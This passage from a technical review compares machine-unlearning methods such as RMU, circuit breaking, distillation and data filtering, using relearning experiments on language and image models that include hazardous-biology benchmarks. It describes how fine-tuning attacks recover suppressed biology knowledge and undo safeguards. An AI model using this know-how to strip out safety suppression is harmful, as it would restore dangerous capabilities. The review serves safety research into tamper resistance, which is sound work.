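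Neither model has a head start if both give the same outputs before relearning begins. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) matched the models' outputs in two settings.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 100 million | About 300 million |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
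| Training of the original model | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | 1,000 steps, about 100 million tokens |
| Relearning budget | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

In each setting, the researchers trained one model on both skills (the original model) and another on only the first (the never-trained model). They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The never-trained model was the teacher, and the training texts covered both skills. One student started from the original model's weights and had to learn to respond to Korean or multiplication problems like a model that had never encountered them. Another started from random weights.

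The difference between student and teacher fell to nearly zero for both students. Lee and colleagues then retrained all three models on the removed skill, trying ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and taking the best result at each point. The student made from the original model relearned quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned slowly, at about the same pace as the teacher. This order held at every learning rate. The language test used less than 1% as much Korean text as the original model had seen in pretraining.

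This is the clearest evidence for leftover knowledge in these experiments. In terms of the one-feature calculation, the models start with the same logit but relearn at different speeds, so the difference must come from something in the weights that doesn't show in their outputs. The outputs agree on average over many texts, and may still differ slightly on some of them. But the student made from random weights had the same imperfect agreement and no advantage in relearning.

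The Korean lasted surprisingly well through the matching, which took about as much training as the original model's pretraining, whereas 1% as much had removed most of the French from Luo and colleagues' bilingual model. The two experiments differ in many ways, including model size and learning rate, but it seems especially relevant that the bilingual model saw no French during fine-tuning, while the student in the matching experiment kept processing Korean text and only had to change its responses. This may have kept the features for reading Korean in use. If so, suppression that trains on the forget set could preserve more of the underlying knowledge than leaving the topic out of later training. Nobody has tested this directly in these models.

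### Moving the behavior to fresh weights

A developer who wants a model to unlearn Korean will not normally have a model never trained on Korean to imitate, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary suppression methods. One method, maximum entropy, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on forget-set text. In the arithmetic model, ten steps of this training cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Retraining quickly restored the skill, as it also did after RMU and after gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

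Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a student with random weights. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a never-trained model. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 7% of multiplication and division problems and had dropped to 62% on addition and subtraction. They suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher balances forgetting and retaining poorly.

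Starting again from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. A cheaper variant, called UNDO, damages the suppressed model only partly and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random weights

Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting α = β = 1 makes it completely random. In the main experiments β was 0.1, so the damage mostly shrank the weights. At α = 0.6, for example, each weight kept 40% of its value and received a little noise. The suppressed model then served as the teacher until the damaged copy regained 95% of its performance on the retain set or went through the pretraining data once.

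More damage slowed relearning but meant the model needed more training to repair. In the language setting, relearning was already noticeably slower at α = 0.2. In arithmetic, it slowed meaningfully only from about α = 0.55, so the leftover skill there survived much heavier damage. Repair at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest settings, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining took.

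The method was harder to apply to an existing model. Google's language model Gemma-2-2B had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and Lee and colleagues could use only 300 million for the repair. With α = 0.25, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, its score fell to 25%, which is what guessing would give.

These results show that fast relearning depends on weights inherited from the original model, but not what in those weights is responsible. If suppression had sharpened a feature that identifies Korean text, starting from random weights would remove that feature along with the leftover knowledge, and shrinking the weights would weaken both. The residual-knowledge and contrastive-feature explanations therefore both predict that distillation slows relearning.

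### Image generators that disagree

Leftover knowledge does not always give a suppressed model an advantage. The image generators in *UNO* were small networks, with 0.6 million parameters for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 8.7 million for celebrity faces from CelebA. The digit generators had to unlearn the digit 1 and the face generators had to unlearn male faces. After the 50 relearning steps, on 20 images of the forgotten class, a classifier counted how many of 128 new images belonged to that class. The study reports the change in that share relative to the retrained control:

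relative recovery = change in the unlearned model / change in the retrained model

A value above 1 means that the unlearned model recovered more than the control.

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.32 | – |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |

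The last three methods adjust the training direction to reduce conflict between the forget set and the retain set. The dashes mark methods that broke the face generator. Gradient ascent and the method that alternates ascent and descent also ruined the digit generator's image quality, so their low scores may only reflect that damage. The other four digit generators still produced good images.

The ratios are consistent with an increase of 111 images out of 128 in the retrained digit generator, compared with 29 to 32 in the four intact unlearned ones. For faces, they are consistent with an increase of 70 images in the control and 93 to 107 in the unlearned models. Even the smallest of these gaps is larger than we would expect from the random choice of images, but these are single runs, so they don't show how much a second run would differ.

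The four methods give similar results within each dataset, but the results for the two datasets are opposite, so the data or the network seems to matter more than the method. *UNO* takes the slow recovery of the digits as a sign that the models had truly forgotten them. That is possible, but deep suppression could also make recovery slow if the control already had a good feature for the skill, as in the one-feature calculation. A digit generator trained without 1s may well have such a feature, because it has drawn plenty of straight strokes in 4s and 7s. A generator that makes no 1s has a starting score of zero whether it strongly suppresses them or doesn't suppress them at all.

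### Telling the old skill from the suppression

In all of these comparisons, the suppressed model once had the skill and then went through suppression, while the never-trained model did neither, so any difference in relearning speed combines the two effects. Leftover knowledge is the simpler explanation for faster relearning, especially for the grammar model and the bilingual model, since neither was trained on forget-set data while it was forgetting. Without that data to contrast with the retained data, training put little pressure on the network to sharpen a feature that separates the two. These two experiments are therefore a poor test of the contrastive-feature explanation, which was proposed for gradient ascent and maximum entropy, methods that train on both kinds of data.

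Lee and colleagues' student with random weights comes close to the missing comparison. It had never learned Korean, it received the same matching training on Korean text as the other student, and it then learned Korean no faster than its teacher. Training on Korean text with outputs from a model that had not learned the language therefore gave it no noticeable advantage. But this training never pushed the student's Korean below the level of such a model, as gradient ascent would, and the student was also learning English from scratch at the same time. A better test would apply maximum entropy or gradient ascent to the finished English-only model and then teach it Korean. Lee and colleagues had the models and methods for this but do not report trying it.

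Jain and colleagues compared two ways of making models forget the same skill, counting "a"s. Some models forgot it as a side effect of learning to count "b"s. Others were trained to answer wrongly, by giving the number of "b"s when asked for the number of "a"s. Both kinds relearned the skill with similar efficiency, and faster than models that had never had it. If active suppression had greatly strengthened the model's features, the second kind should have been clearly faster than the first. A modest gain is harder to rule out, because the models trained to answer wrongly may have started relearning from further behind.

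## Biology knowledge: unlearning compared with filtered training data

Researchers can leave an invented grammar out of a training set completely, but biology is harder to exclude because articles on medicine, farming and even history contain some of it. A model trained on filtered natural text therefore only approximates a model that has never seen biology, and relearning savings measured against it depend on how much biology the filter missed.

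### Confining biology to a few weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled 3.7% of the text as biology. The weak filter removed those articles from one model's training data. The strict filter, used for another model, also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both models trained for as many steps as the original model, so they trained more on the remaining text.

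Selective gradient masking keeps the biology articles in the training data but uses each article's label to control which weights the article updates. Before training, the researchers reserve one of each layer's 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units for biology. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and hidden units process each position separately.

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
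|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the other articles | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

For a biology article, the training program calculates every gradient, then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero before the update. Those weights help to predict the article but are not trained on it. The 10% sample trains the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which deletes what they had learned.

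Most articles go through ordinary training, and some of them contain biology that the classifier missed. The method can remove part of this too. The researchers tested it on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could withhold labels on purpose. Unlabeled Spanish stories mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, deleting those weights left a model that predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

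### How much text it takes to relearn biology

The researchers also applied RMU to the original Wikipedia model. They then fine-tuned each of the four models on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the original model's. The savings in this table are calculated from the number of tokens each model needed.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Savings against weak filter | Savings against strict filter |
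|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0 | 0.08 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | −0.08 | 0 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | −0.08 | 0 |

Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens. The filtered models needed more than 60% of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. The step counts are all multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers measured the loss only every 25 steps. If so, the RMU model's savings against the weak filter could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.92, and the weak filter's apparent disadvantage of 25 steps is a single measurement interval. The test covers only one version of RMU, trained for 250 steps on batches of four texts.

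The result for selective gradient masking helps show where the savings in relearning come from. The model had processed every biology article during pretraining, but after the researchers deleted the weights that had learned from those articles, it relearned biology as slowly as a model trained without biology or three neighboring subjects. This fits the residual-knowledge explanation but does not test the contrastive one, because selective gradient masking never trains a model to behave differently on biology.

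Slow relearning could also have been a sign of damage. On general topics, the masked model was only as good as the original model would have been with about 5% less training compute. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, where their loss on general topics was slightly higher than the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, though its biology loss fell faster at first, before the two curves met. The researchers think some of its biology knowledge was only superficially erased.

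### Why loss needs calibrating

These comparisons use loss, which can overstate how much knowledge suppression has removed from a model. The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it becomes very large when that probability is close to zero. A model can retain the information needed to pick the right biology term for a sentence and still have a high loss because it has been trained to give all biology terms a low probability.

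Suppose the answer to every blank in a test is one of four terms, each correct equally often. A model without the relevant knowledge gives each term a probability of 25%. A suppressed model gives the four terms a combined probability of 0.01%, but 70% of that goes to the correct term.

| Model | Probability of the right term | Loss | Loss after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 25% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
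| Suppressed | 0.007% | 9.57 | 0.36 |

Calibration adds an amount to each vocabulary word's logit that is the same in every sentence. Raising all four terms together restores the suppressed model's 70%, but it can't help the ignorant model, which has no preference among the terms. *Beyond Data Filtering* trained 50,257 of these adjustments for each model, one for each vocabulary entry, on both biology and other text. The loss on other text had 100 times the weight of the loss on biology text, so that the adjustments would not improve biology predictions by making biology terms more likely everywhere.

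Fine-tuning can make the same correction in a few steps, so a high uncalibrated loss is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning relearning takes. *DETER* compares two models with 113 million parameters in which medical text was suppressed during pretraining. The optimizer kept separate running averages for pretraining and suppression in one model and shared them in the other. The model with separate averages ended with a loss on biomedical papers 0.47 above an unfiltered model's, and the model with shared averages ended 10.99 above it. But they needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as a model with filtering alone. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps.

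### The same suppressed model against different filters

A filtered model can already have a good deal of biology knowledge when relearning starts. Even the weakly filtered Wikipedia model predicted biology text as well as the original model would have with 5% of its training compute.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on biomedical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the study compared one RMU model with three filtered ones.

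| Filtered model | Fine-tuning needed, relative to RMU | Savings of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 1.5 times | 0.33 |
| Medical words visible, but excluded from the loss | 3 times | 0.67 |
| Medical words replaced by a placeholder | 13 times | 0.92 |

The savings range from 0.33 to 0.92 even though the suppressed model is the same throughout. Removing whole documents misses medical passages in documents on other subjects, which probably largely explains why the lowest figure is so low. An unfiltered model could have matched the document-filtered model's medical loss with about a thirtieth of the compute, and the placeholder model's with less than one seven-thousandth. But the placeholder model may be a poor baseline for a different reason. Its training data rarely included medical words, so part of its fine-tuning must have gone into learning words such as "artery",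 which people know without having studied medicine.

### A filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models large enough to answer questions about biology, so they could measure knowledge directly instead of relying on loss. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a final phase on higher-quality text. The weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only about 5%.

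The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that relates to biological threats but isn't dangerous itself. A model can do better than guessing on the original test without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and for 32% of the questions, three other language models all chose the correct answer without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. They also ran a version in which the model sees each answer separately, and they compared the probabilities it gave them. Guessing scores 25% on both the reduced set and this second version.

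| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% |

Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU test. The unfiltered and weakly filtered models both scored 45%, and the strongly filtered model scored 43%.

The researchers compared filtering with two safeguards that they applied to the model already trained on unfiltered data. One was circuit breaking, and the other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which an optimizer searches for changes to the model's activations that bring out the unwanted answers and the model learns to resist those changes. Before any fine-tuning, these safeguards worked about as well as filtering. They lowered the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did and the other scores slightly less.

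The filtered and suppressed models responded differently to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers, including the papers from which the test questions came. The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards. That corresponds to training savings above 0.9 for the suppressed models, somewhat more than in the Wikipedia experiment. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The suppressed models must have kept the knowledge, because Wikipedia text on other subjects could hardly have taught it.

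The experiment can measure only a small recovery, however, because the unfiltered model answers only 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which leaves a filtered model 8 or 9 percentage points to recover. A stronger attack might also have succeeded sooner. All the reported fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their attacks as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

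A later study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), disputes the reason for the resistance. It uses the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and reports that a low-compute change to the unfiltered model's parameterization reproduces the filtered model's apparent resistance. Parameterization is the way a model's weights encode its behavior, and two models with different parameterizations can behave identically but respond differently to training.

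In the one-feature model, for example, we can replace the weight *w* with 0.1*u* and start *u* at ten times the old value of *w*. Every output stays the same, but under plain gradient descent the logit now moves 100 times more slowly, because the factor of 0.1 shrinks both the gradient and the effect of each update. An attacker could compensate by raising the learning rate, but in a large network different weights may need different corrections, so the remedy is less obvious.

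Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. This doesn't imply that the filtered model knows the biology, since it scored low from the start, as expected from its filtered training data. Fast relearning is likewise weak evidence that a model has knowledge, because suppression changes the weights and might make them easier or harder to train for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

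### When the prompt contains the answer

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed facts but can still use them when they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking, including those also trained on filtered data, often failed even though the prompt contained the answer.

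A filtered model lacks particular facts about the topic but has the general biology knowledge and reading skills to understand a passage about it. Circuit breaking interferes with processing the topic at all, so it also keeps the model from using facts that the user supplies. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology papers, neither method, nor the two combined, prevented the models from answering questions that came with the abstract.

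### Suppressing a model that never learned the subject

Filtered models with circuit breaking, the rarest combination in the two-by-two design, learned the biology no faster than models with filtering alone, and possibly a little more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by training models on false biology. They had a language model rewrite papers with incorrect facts and mixed the results into the final phase of pretraining. This slightly slowed later learning on the multiple-choice test but often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with the topic to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, exposure to a subject can help a model even when every statement is wrong, which makes it harder to interpret gradient ascent on a never-trained model.

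*DETER* measures the same case for medical knowledge. The researchers removed the fifth of their web text that ranked highest for medical content, which included 99% of the medical documents. They applied RMU to some of the finished models. For others, they took a step of gradient ascent on the removed medical text after every 50 steps of pretraining. They then counted how many tokens of biomedical papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on similar papers, using the best learning rate for each model.

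| Parameters | Filter only | Filter, then RMU | Filter, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Learning took 34 to 47% more training after RMU. It took about 5% more after gradient ascent on a finished model, a result reported only for 521 million parameters. The one-feature model predicts that gradient ascent will slow learning by about 1% if suppression leaves the feature unchanged, and clearly speed it up if suppression sharpens the feature. The results are closer to the predicted slowdown.

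They are also very small in absolute terms. Each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens, so the models with filtering alone reached the target in about three steps, and RMU added roughly one. The direction is the same at all four model sizes, with three fine-tuning runs for each model. But the extra step may be just the time it takes to undo RMU.

The scores on medical questions support that reading. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it at the target. The filtered model had matched the unfiltered model on biomedical papers without getting any better at medical questions, presumably by learning how such papers are written. The RMU model's gap fell from 5.35 to 1.63, about where the filtered model's already was. The models therefore reached the target too early to show whether suppression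 helps a model learn medicine itself. In longer runs, the RMU model's loss on papers dropped steeply and then approached the filtered model's curve. A model with a sharper feature should have pulled ahead after reaching the same score, but the study does not report that the RMU model did.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* offers some evidence that the filtered models did have a medical feature to sharpen. A simple classifier using a filtered model's activations can separate medical words from other words almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, but it does worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtered models therefore seem to have a feature for medicine as a whole, the kind that would distinguish the forget set from the retain set, but lack some of the finer features that medical knowledge would provide.

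Suppression during pretraining had a much larger effect. Learning took 3 to 20 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, with the largest increase in the largest model, although even that model needed only 0.01% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining. A low starting point probably doesn't explain all of the increase, because the loss fell gradually instead of dropping in the first few steps as it did after RMU. In the one-feature model, a twentyfold increase would correspond to a feature about 4.5 times weaker, which would be the reverse of sharpening. The researchers leave it to future work to examine the models' internals and determine whether suppression removed medical knowledge that had slipped through the filter or changed how the network represents medicine.

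## Scores above the original after relearning

The main evidence for the contrastive-feature explanation comes from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, in which the language model Yi-6B often scored higher on its forget set after suppression and relearning than it had originally. The paper suggests that unlearning acts as "contrastive regularization", sharpening features that relearning can then use. But relearning also adds training on the forget set, and the paper does not report giving the original model the same extra training.

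### A hundred rounds of unlearning

The main experiments used six methods to suppress a collection of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, the forget set, in Yi-6B. Gradient ascent (GA) and NPO lower the probability the model gives to the forget set, without a term to preserve performance on other text. GA+GD adds ordinary training on the retain set, while GA+KL and NPO+KL add a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities on the retain set. Random labels trains the model to predict randomly chosen tokens instead of the correct ones.

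Some models received a single unlearning request, while others received 6 or 100 in a row, each applied to the model produced by the previous one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the combined forget set from all its requests and measured its accuracy on that same set.

They sort the results into four regimes, according to whether the retain set suffered too and whether relearning brought the forget set back.

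| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set collapses too | GA, 100 requests, low learning rate | GA, 100 requests, high learning rate |
| Retain set mostly survives | Single requests | The goal of unlearning |

The study found only a "seemingly irreversible" example of the last regime, and relearning in that experiment used retain-set or unrelated text instead of the forget set. The study sets no exact thresholds between the regimes, and it counts scores above the original as full recovery.

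Four internal measures accompany the scores. PCA similarity compares the direction in which a layer's activations vary most across a set of texts in the original and changed models. PCA shift measures how far a layer's average activation has moved along the original model's two main directions, and the mean PCA distance is that distance averaged over all layers. Centered kernel alignment measures whether texts that had similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Fisher information estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight by averaging that weight's squared gradient.

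These measures can reveal damage that accuracy does not. With GA and 100 requests, a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ cut forget-set accuracy to 9.1% and a rate of 3×10⁻⁵ cut it to almost zero. Accuracy was very low in both models, but the mean PCA distance was 11.5 in the first and 133 in the second, and only the first recovered. However, none of the measures was designed to detect a stronger forget-set feature. In the GA models that overshot, relearning brought the mean PCA distance on the forget set down to between 1.4 and 2.2. Their average activations therefore ended close to where they had started, but some sharpening could still have gone unnoticed.

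### The models that forgot least gained most

In Yi-6B's main results, relearned scores on abstracts and code exceeded the original model's only in runs with 100 requests and one of the two lower learning rates. The original model's forget-set accuracy was 78.9%. The study gives two values for some of the suppressed scores, and the table shows both, but the relearned scores are consistent.

| Method | Suppressed, 3×10⁻⁶ | Relearned | Suppressed, 5×10⁻⁶ | Relearned |
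|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.4 or 3.8 | 80.5 | 0.1 | 80.8 |
| GA | 16.8 | 80.8 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| GA+KL | 3.8 or 35.4 | 81.0 | 9.1 | 81.1 |
| NPO | 78.3 | 81.2 | 51.0 or 50.1 | 82.7 |
| GA+GD | 78.8 | 81.8 | 3.6 | 81.2 |
| NPO+KL | 78.8 or 78.4 | 83.8 | 77.6 | 83.8 |

All twelve relearned models beat the original, by 1.1 to 4.9 points. NPO+KL, which had suppressed almost nothing, produced the biggest gains. At the lower rate, the three models that still scored above 78% before relearning scored highest after it. The extra pass through the forget set is a more natural explanation for these gains than sharper features, because suppression that barely changes a model's answers is unlikely to make its features much sharper. A model that has forgotten little can improve throughout the pass, while a heavily suppressed one must first recover what it lost.

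The methods differ in more than how much they suppress, so it also helps to compare each method with itself at the two learning rates. GA+GD lowered the model's score to 78.8% at one rate and 3.6% at the other, but the relearned scores were only 0.6 points apart. NPO is the exception that fits the contrastive-feature explanation, since the version that forgot more ended 1.5 points higher. Averaged over all six methods, raising the learning rate changed the final score by only 0.1 points. This comparison is also imperfect, because the study labels each run with a single learning rate, which may have applied to relearning as well.

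The same table contains a better argument for sharpening. The one-feature calculation showed that protecting the retain set during suppression creates pressure to strengthen the feature. GA+GD, GA+KL and NPO+KL all protect the retain set, and at both learning rates each scored higher after relearning than the same method without protection, by an average of 1.2 points. At the higher rate, suppression had brought GA and its two variants below 10%, so the difference there can't come from one having forgotten much less. But protection may also raise scores by limiting damage to the network, and GA+GD also trains on related text.

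A difference of 1.2 points is also about the size of the variation between runs. The researchers repeated the GA experiments with four random seeds, shuffling the order of the requests. The relearned scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points at the lower rate and 1.2 at the higher. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 78.1% to 81.9% for the average relearned score at the higher rate, which includes the original's 78.9%. For GA at a rate of 6×10⁻⁶, the researchers report a relearned score of 78.21% in one place and 79.20% in another, on either side of the original's score. NPO+KL's gain of 4.9 points is probably too large to come from this variation, but the researchers report no repeated runs for that method.

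Four other methods show the same ordering more clearly: RMU; UnDIAL, which trains the model on its own outputs with the target tokens made less likely; AltPO, which rewards alternative answers; and PDU, which treats preserving the retain set as a constraint.

| Method | Suppressed, 3×10⁻⁶ | Relearned | Suppressed, 5×10⁻⁶ | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.9 | 79.8 | 22.1 | 78.5 |
| UnDIAL | 46.5 | 79.5 | 27.4 | 79.1 |
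| AltPO | 41.7 | 77.6 | 19.8 | 75.9 |
| PDU | 36.2 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 72.1 |

Only RMU and UnDIAL scored above the original after relearning, by at most 0.9 points. At each learning rate, the methods ranked in the same order before and after relearning. Each method also scored lower after relearning when it had suppressed the capability more.

Results from other language models are less consistent. In three models, 100 rounds of GA reduced accuracy to below 2%. After relearning, Qwen2.5-3B finished 3.2 points above its original score, Qwen3-8B 1.4 points above and Llama-3-8B 0.1 points above. Qwen2.5-3B's large increase could mean that suppression helped, or that this smaller model had more to gain from seeing the text again.

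### Where the overshoot disappears

After a single unlearning request, relearning brought Yi-6B back to about 75–79%, and no model passed the original. Extra training would explain this if the accumulated forget set of 100 requests provided many more training steps, which it probably did. The contrastive-feature explanation would also predict less overshoot, since suppression has less time to sharpen features during a single request. The number of requests changes both the suppression and the relearning, so these runs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

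The score after relearning depends on the amount and type of data used, even for the same suppressed model. One GA model that had fallen to 0% reached 67.3% after relearning on a tenth of the forget set, 77.1% on six tenths and 79.2% on all of it. An equal amount of retain-set text raised the score to 75.9%, and unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. Only the full forget set raised the score above the original model's, by 0.3 points.

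Relearning can also lower a score. With six requests at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, the GA+GD model still had an accuracy of 77.0% before relearning. Training on the forget set then reduced it to 61.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, fell from 37.8% to 7.3%. The learning rate was likely too high for fine-tuning. A relearned score therefore depends on how well the second round of training went, as well as on what remained after suppression.

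The study's measure of overshoot also favors memorization, because the models are trained and tested on the same text, the forget set. A better feature for scientific abstracts or code should also help with abstracts and code that the model did not see during relearning. The retain set contains text from the same domain, but none of the twelve overshooting models beat the original's retain-set accuracy of 65.5% by more than 0.1 points. This gives little support to the study's suggestion that suppression and relearning lead to patterns that generalize better. Relearning could still have produced a sharper feature that applies only to the kind of text in the forget set, but detecting it would require testing on new text of that kind.

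### The missing comparison

Neither the main results nor the appendices report a score for the original Yi-6B after the same fine-tuning on the forget set. The closest substitute is NPO+KL at the lower learning rate, which was still almost as accurate as the original when relearning began. It reached 83.8%, which suggests that the original might have done about as well. But GA+GD and NPO also started within a point of the original, and they reached only 81.8% and 81.2%. Something other than the starting score, either the method or chance, must explain those differences.

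If the original model also reached about 84%, extra training would be enough to explain the overshoot. If it stayed near 79% in repeated runs, leftover knowledge could not explain NPO+KL's lead, because the original has all of that knowledge. The suppression phase would then have helped, either by pushing down the forget set or through its many additional training steps on the retain set. A second comparison could show which, by giving the original model only the retain-set part of the NPO+KL training before it trains on the forget set. An intermediate result in the first comparison, such as 81%, would mean extra training explains some of the gain and the suppression phase the rest.

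All the models should also practice until their scores level off, since the benefit of a sharper feature may show only late in relearning.

### Forgetting that helps beyond extra training

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison for image classifiers in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. They tested whether a network can improve by alternately forgetting and relearning its task, using five image datasets with few examples per class. One earlier method, knowledge evolution, resets part of the network to new random values at the start of each round and then trains the whole network again. Their own method, later-layer forgetting, resets only the later layers. They compared both with a network that trained for just as long without resets.

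After the first round of training, the standard network correctly classified 51.0% of the test photographs of flowers.

| Training | Three-round version | Ten-round version |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Knowledge evolution | 58.0% | 63.3% |
| Later-layer forgetting | 63.5% | 70.9% |

After ten rounds, knowledge evolution seems to add 12.3 points to the first-round score, but uninterrupted training adds 15.9. Knowledge evolution trailed uninterrupted training on all five datasets with this training loss, though it led on three of them with another loss. Later-layer forgetting adds 19.9 points after ten rounds, 4.0 more than uninterrupted training. It beat uninterrupted training on every dataset in this comparison, so forgetting can sometimes provide an advantage beyond the effect of longer training.

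Zhou and colleagues also looked for the source of the gain. Accuracy did not improve when they froze the early layers and kept relearning only the later ones. It did improve when they gave the later layers new random values each round, froze them, and trained the early layers. Reusing the same random values every round worked much worse. The early layers seem to develop better features because those features have to remain useful as the rest of the network changes.

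Here forgetting does improve a network's features, but the method does not contrast a forget set with a retain set. The resets affect the whole task, and relearning takes place over several rounds, unlike the single relearning phase that followed suppression in Yi-6B. The benefit also varies by dataset, with later-layer forgetting bringing a significant gain on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) uses a related cycle of forgetting and relearning to train image classifiers to withstand adversarial inputs.

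### Overshoot after deleting neurons

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) also reports overshoot but has no such comparison. The researchers trained small language models to find names of people, places and organizations in text. They then deleted the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names and retrained the model on the full task. As a control, they deleted the same number of neurons at random from DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names the model finds.

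| Stage | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons | DistilBERT, place-name neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.434 | 0.443 | 0.937 |
| After deletion | 0.385 | 0.219 | 0.034 |
| 2 passes of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 | 0.915 |
| 4 passes | 0.472 | 0.402 | 0.924 |
| 6 passes | 0.495 | 0.436 | 0.926 |
| 8 passes | 0.507 | 0.453 | 0.928 |

DistilGPT2 ended 17% above its original score, but the original had trained for only three passes through the data, and retraining added eight more. The retrained model's score was still rising at the last measurement, which suggests that the original had not finished learning the task. DistilBERT started from a much higher score, with little left to gain, and never quite returned to it.

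Even after random deletion, relearning raised the score slightly above the original. The gain was larger after deleting place-name neurons, but that model had also lost far less of its performance, as with the least suppressed versions of Yi-6B. These scores cover every kind of name, so DistilGPT2's improvement may have come entirely from names other than place names. Lo and colleagues do not report results from training the intact model for another eight passes, which would show how much of the gain requires deletion.

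### Relearned models that stay below the original

Overshoot is less common when the test uses questions that were not part of relearning. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) aimed to turn the language model Mistral-7B into a believable beginner at Python programming whom a human student could teach. They suppressed 10% to 50% of the questions on 16 programming topics by training the model toward plausible wrong answers. They then retrained it on the correct answers to the same questions and tested it on 730 other questions about those topics.

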